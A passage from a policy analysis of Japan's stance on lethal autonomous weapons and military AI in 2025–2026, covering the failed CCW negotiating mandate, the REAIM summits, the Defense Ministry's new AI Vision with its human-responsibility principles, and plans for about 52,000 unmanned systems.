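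The uncertainty matters most for the 2026 resolution, because a vote for it would have supported negotiations that the United States, Japan's main ally, opposed. It would also have gone further than anything Ichikawa said in Geneva seven weeks earlier. Voting for the 2023 resolution committed Japan to little more than writing a paper.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the parties never adopted one. Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favor of a binding instrument and about a dozen against.

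The United States wanted a non-binding document because states could update it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It wanted a first version by the end of 2029. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four others wanted a draft protocol within a year. A compromise with broad support would have set a 2028 deadline for negotiating a protocol.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the compromise failed. By Thursday evening delegations had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", and overnight it was reduced to an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text still required the GGE to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts.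 By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

Under the final mandate, the GGE will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and report in 2028. It will also recommend whether the parties should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. That recommendation needs consensus too, so Russia or the United States can block it. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward", according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The mandate does move the talks forward, because the group will now draft a text, but no state has agreed to be bound by it.

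Japan took part, but its position at the conference is unclear. 日本時事新聞 found no remarks by Japan in the published documents, and no statement has turned up elsewhere. Japan may still have spoken, since much of the bargaining took place in private. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted supporters of a binding instrument in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but it is unconfirmed whether Japan was among them. The best guide to Japan's position is still its September statement, which neither asked for a binding protocol nor rejected one.

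### The argument over consensus

Campaigners blamed the outcome on the consensus rule. Løvold quotes a statement by Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a US group that works on AI risks, calling the outcome "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years". Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to pursue rules outside the CCW.

This criticism applies to Japan's position, although the critics did not single Japan out. A government that supports rules in principle and insists on consensus can leave it to Russia or the United States to block binding rules, without ever having to vote against a treaty itself.

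Japan responds that rules without the major powers would be ineffective. 日本時事新聞 finds this reasonable given Japan's national interest. Russia and North Korea opposed the October resolution, and China abstained. If these three neighbors stayed out of a protocol, it would bind Japan but not restrict their weapons.

The protocol's effect on Japan would depend on what it banned. A ban limited to lethal weapons with no human involvement would have little effect, since Japan says it has no intention of developing them. The ICRC wants broader prohibitions, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Japan has not renounced all such weapons, and a ban could restrict systems it sees as a way to make up for a shortage of personnel.

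Japan doesn't apply its argument to every weapon, though. In November 2025 it held the presidency of the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which the United States, Russia and China have never joined, so it evidently thinks a treaty can be worth having without them. In its statements on LAWS from 2024 to 2026, Japan doesn't argue that autonomous weapons matter more to the military balance in East Asia than mines do, although it could.

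Japan faces a harder problem with its second category, fully autonomous lethal weapons. It says states must not permit them, yet concedes that international humanitarian law (IHL) doesn't explicitly require human involvement. A country that believed its weapons could comply with IHL without human involvement could reject Japan's view and break no agreed rule. A political declaration would make rejecting that view more awkward, but not unlawful.

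The GGE meets again on 1 March 2027. Because its new mandate includes a recommendation on legal form, Japan will find it harder to treat that question as secondary. 日本時事新聞 has called on the government to explain before the meeting whether it still holds its 2024 position, which countries it wants to include and what rules it wants them to accept.

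## After the US-led process stopped, 2025 and 2026

The states that endorsed the Political Declaration pledged to keep discussing how to implement it. The United States organized one plenary meeting and a set of working groups for them, then stopped. Japan has since pursued the subject through the REAIM summits and at home. Its Ministry of Defense replaced its AI policy in November 2026 while drafting plans to buy tens of thousands of drones.

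### One plenary and three working groups

The US State Department hosted the plenary on 19 and 20 March 2024. Akin counted 161 participants from 60 countries. The declaration had 54 endorsers at the time, so at least six of those countries had not endorsed it. The endorsing states planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. Japan chaired none of them, and its part in their work is unconfirmed. The declaration reportedly had 58 endorsers by December 2024.

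Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, an article published the week of the February 2026 summit, reports that the process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025. It doesn't mention the US withdrawing its endorsement, so as far as is known, the US has stopped convening the other states but has not renounced the declaration.

The declaration formally remains intact. None of its six pledges depends on the United States, and Japan or any other endorsing state could call the next meeting. But the United States wrote the declaration and makes much of the world's AI, and its own policy now differs greatly from the ten measures. Just Security cites the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and allows the military "any lawful use" of the technology.

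Japan has also lost the meetings at which its Ministry of Defense had planned to learn from other countries.

### Japan and the REAIM summits

The REAIM summits bring governments together with companies, academics and campaigners. The first, in The Hague in 2023, produced a Call to Action. The second, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action, which lists 20 actions and was endorsed by more than 60 countries. China did not endorse it, mainly because it called for human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Just Security calls the Blueprint an important step but "light on how to operationalize the various actions".

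The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, was supposed to address that weakness. Only 35 of the 85 states attending signed its outcome document, the Pathways to Action, at first. The United States and China declined, and China did so even though the document doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

Spain's foreign ministry later published REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), a list of 45 endorsers that includes Japan. The list is undated, so it doesn't show whether Japan signed at the summit or joined afterwards. Japan's part in the first two summits is unconfirmed, but it has now accepted both earlier documents as a starting point, because the Pathways expressly build on them.

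Japan endorsed the Pathways, although the United States, China and Russia have not. This is somewhat at odds with its position on autonomous weapons, where it insists that rules can be effective only if the major military powers take part. The obvious explanation is that the Pathways are voluntary and don't restrict anything Japan wants to do.

### What the Pathways add to the ten measures

Much of the REAIM text covers the same ground as the declaration: legal reviews, testing, training, audit trails and well-defined uses. It is more specific in several places:

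- **Decision support.** Software that advises commanders should "support, not replace" human judgment. How closely people need to be involved depends partly on their training and fatigue.
- **Training.** Operators and their chain of command should have a structured period of familiarization before they use a system in operations.
- **Procurement.** States should write testing requirements into the way they buy equipment as well as the way they develop it.
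- **Service life.** They should update risk assessments as systems and threats change, report incidents, and consider clear procedures for investigating what went wrong.
- **Tampering.** They should protect data against theft and "poisoning", in which an enemy corrupts the examples a model learns from.
- **Responsibility.** The text encourages each state to name a contact point, for example a Chief Responsible AI Officer.
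- **Openness between states.** Governments could share their methods of legal review, visit one another's facilities and arrange to communicate in a crisis.

The Pathways' items on decision support and procurement are especially relevant to the target-selection system that Japan plans for its Joint Operations Command. They cover both the purchase of such software and the decision an officer has to make about whether its first choice of target is right.

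The Pathways are more detailed than the declaration, but their commitments are weaker. They only "invite" governments, companies and others to act, "as applicable", and they recommend sharing information where consistent with national security.

### The General Assembly takes up military AI

After the Seoul summit, its hosts took the subject of military AI to the UN General Assembly. A large majority supported their 2024 resolution, which asked the Secretary-General to gather views on AI in the military domain and write a report. The Secretary-General recommended a dedicated process open to all states. In October 2025, the organizers proposed a more modest step, three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026.

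The United States had supported the first resolution but voted against the second. According to Just Security, the United States objected that the text risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralized control over a critical technology and over American forces. The same month, Mexico introduced a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, the subject missing from the declaration's final text. No nuclear-armed state supported Mexico's resolution.

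Japan's votes on these three resolutions and its part in the June exchange are unconfirmed. A separate process on military AI would suit Japan, which wants to keep the subject apart from LAWS.

That separation may be hard to preserve. Just Security predicted that if the GGE failed to get a full negotiating mandate, supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons would push for one through the General Assembly. Governments would then be unlikely to agree to a second formal process for the rest of military AI, and might merge the two subjects or set the broader one aside. The November 2026 Review Conference gave the GGE less than a full negotiating mandate, so Japan may soon have to argue for keeping the subjects separate in the General Assembly, which decides by majority.

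### The Defense AI Vision

Defense Minister Shinjiro Koizumi announced on 15 November 2026 that the ministry would revise its 2024 Basic Policy. *Japan Defense Ministry to Release AI Guidelines at End-Nov* (2026), a Jiji Press report, quotes him as saying, "AI is an area where things change rapidly". The ministry published the result, the Defense AI Vision, on 27 November.

The most detailed account is 日本時事新聞's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」* (2026). The Vision keeps the 2024 policy's ideas about human involvement, data and responsible use, but goes beyond that policy's focus on applying AI to particular problems. The ministry now wants to change how the Self-Defense Forces work as a whole, so that information moves without interruption from sensors to commanders, units and supply depots.

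It also covers different technologies, AI agents and "physical AI". An AI agent connects to several systems and carries out a series of tasks within the authority people have given it. Physical AI helps robots perceive their surroundings and act.

The five principles are:

1. Humans hold judgment and responsibility.
2. The ministry uses AI responsibly, on the basis of law and rules.
3. AI must be safe, reliable, transparent and accountable.
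4. The ministry secures the ability to keep using the technology and data it needs, on its own terms.
5. Projects start from the mission, and the ministry introduces and improves AI quickly.

The English wording that drew most attention in the Defence Ministry's new AI vision is that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility". The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry's new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026), a Kyodo News report, describes this as stronger than the 2024 policy, which said "human involvement must be ensured". The new vision is clearly stronger in one respect, because it gives the people involved specific duties to set the AI's purpose and the limits of its authority, monitor what it does, supervise it and step in when necessary.

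But the Vision also calls for people to supervise AI according to its use and risk, rather than merely check its output. This could mean closer control, because someone who only clicks "approve" has little influence over what the software does. It could also mean that people see fewer of the individual decisions. For example, an officer who tells an AI agent to look for a missing submarine in radar tracks, satellite images and radio signals can decide which databases it may open and stop it if it goes wrong, but can't read every step. That is reasonable for a search, but with a group of attack drones, the same arrangement might leave a person watching for mistakes rather than approving each attack.

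The Vision doesn't specify which of these it means for weapons, but it does reject a command and control system in which AI makes the decisions. The software should organize information and narrow down the options, and commanders should be able to see, as far as possible, the assumptions, data and degree of certainty behind each proposal. The ministry also promises training against automation bias for supervisors and users, who are to compare the AI's proposals with other information before accepting them.

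The third principle covers equipment in service, for which the 2025 Guideline has no rules. Because an AI system's performance can change after delivery, the ministry wants systems monitored during operations, reassessed periodically, and checked at every software update, with the ability to roll back to an earlier version. If an update made a ship-recognition model start confusing ferries with landing craft, the unit could restore the previous version while engineers looked for the cause. Where technically possible and reasonable, investigators should also be able to trace the data and processing that influenced a decision.

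The Vision raises a security concern that the ten measures don't spell out. The ministry expects enemies to tamper with data or manipulate a model through the information it consults, and it plans to protect models, training data and connected services together. For unmanned systems and logistics, the ministry will look for other ways to continue a mission if the AI or communications fail.

Kojima considers the fourth principle probably the most noteworthy. The ministry wants to avoid excessive dependence on any one technology, product or company, and to be able to update, replace or stop a system when it chooses. Before signing a contract, it would check whether it could later move its data and specifications elsewhere. The ministry does not insist on Japanese products.

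Kojima calls this a rather high hurdle, given how thoroughly American companies dominate the market. Kojima interprets it as Japan accepting that it will use American models, but wanting to be free to switch or stop. That freedom also matters for responsible use, because the ministry can hardly roll back a model if only the supplier controls the versions, and it can't audit records the supplier won't release.

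The Vision also calls for more interoperability with the United States, so that the two countries' systems can work together to track a situation and support decisions. Japan would keep its own power to decide. However, the two governments no longer describe the limits on military AI in the same way. American software built for "any lawful use" may not include the human checks that Japanese policy requires, in which case Japan would have to ask for them in the contract or add them itself.

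**Autonomous weapons.** The Vision repeats that Japan has no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons beyond human involvement. It doesn't mention using such weapons, which Japan's 2024 working paper for the UN also covered, so it leaves out weapons that Japan might buy. As far as is known, the 2024 position still applies, but the ministry, which is planning large purchases, could easily have repeated it in full.

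The Vision contains no budget, timetable or list of systems. The ministry will put these into implementation plans, which should give each priority project a responsible person, a schedule and measures of success. As 日本時事新聞 points out, the plans will also have to show which missions need human supervision and at what stage a person can intervene. Until then, nobody outside the ministry can tell how much the first principle will change.

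The ministry has decided that its chief digital officer will also be responsible for AI and data. This could satisfy the Pathways' suggestion of a responsible-AI officer if the job includes safeguards as well as promoting AI use. The ministry has also decided to judge its work by changes in missions, such as better decisions or less danger to personnel, rather than by the number of AI systems it introduces, the kind of measure that outside experts criticized in 2025.

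### Plans for 52,000 unmanned systems

The ministry wants AI mainly because it has watched others use it in war. On 4 September 2026 it published an analysis of Iran's conflict with US and Israeli forces. The ministry concluded that fighting with large numbers of drones combined with AI had become established, and that the Self-Defense Forces must not fall behind the US in the speed of their decision-making, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026). Speed can conflict with careful judgment, especially when a force is trying to keep up with an ally that already uses AI to help select targets.

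The scale of the plans emerged the same month. The ministry was considering a target of about 52,000 unmanned systems over the five years from fiscal 2027, unnamed sources told Kyodo, whose report appears as Japan Today's *Japan mulls 52,000 unmanned systems target in 5-year defense buildup*. About 50,000 would be aircraft:

| Planned role | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Long-range attacks on ground targets | 10,000 |
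| Defense against ships | 1,300 |
| Intelligence and surveillance | 7,500 |
| Not specified in the report | 31,000 |

The draft puts the cost of AI and unmanned systems at about 7 trillion yen, six times the amount in the current plan. That would average about 1.4 trillion yen a year over five years, although it includes AI for purposes other than unmanned systems. The Ministry of Defense budgeted 100.1 billion yen for unmanned systems in fiscal 2026, partly for SHIELD, a layered coastal defense it intends to complete in fiscal 2027.

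These numbers come from a preliminary draft of the Defense Buildup Program, one of three security documents that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government is revising. The ministry's fiscal 2027 request, published on 31 August, was 8.9 trillion yen for defense as a whole, and officials expected it to rise significantly once the government adopted the new documents, according to ABC News' *Japan to beef up its defense with drones, AI and missiles* (2026).

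Japan's Ministry of Defense first estimated that it would need 70 to 80 trillion yen over five years, against 43 trillion under the current plan, but by late November the government was discussing 50 to 60 trillion. The ministry still told its main contractors that it would keep its requests for drones and AI unchanged while cutting other purchases, according to a Nikkei Asia report carried by Taiwan's Central News Agency. The cabinet is due to approve the revised documents in mid-December, and the figures could still change.

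The cuts may affect responsible use indirectly. *沒錢難辦事！傳日本5年防衛費削減* (Wu [吳], 2026) relays a Sankei Shimbun report of 2 December that fuel, ammunition, missiles and training face large reductions. If the ministry buys the drones but cuts exercises, operators will have less time to learn what their systems do badly. Measure G of the declaration and the Vision's promise that people will be able to intervene both depend on that practice.

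Not every unmanned system uses AI, and a person flying one drone by remote control raises few new questions. But the ministry is studying how one operator could control several attack drones, and an operator who handles more drones can give less attention to each target. The ministry could limit this problem by capping the number of drones per operator on attack missions, which would also give the phrase "humans bear ultimate command" a meaning that outsiders could check.

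### Criticism in Japan

Domestic criticism has focused more on militarization and money than on human control. On 5 August 2026, more than three months before the Vision appeared, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata, attacked the ministry's annual white paper, which had a new chapter on fighting with unmanned weapons and AI. The newspaper objected that the government wanted to build up the arms industry and mobilize universities and research institutes for military purposes. No government reply has been found.

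Within the governing Liberal Democratic Party, by contrast, the complaint is that the defense budget is too small. One of the party's lawmakers told a defense industry meeting on 18 November that a budget of 50 to 60 trillion yen could cause the industry to collapse. Koizumi has also pressed for more money. Wu reports that he told the chief cabinet secretary, with senior officers present, that the forces could not function on a total in the mid-50 trillions.

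Press reaction to the Vision itself has been mild. 日本時事新聞 finds its direction reasonable for a country with fewer people to recruit, and mainly asks whether the implementation plans will include numerical measures of success.
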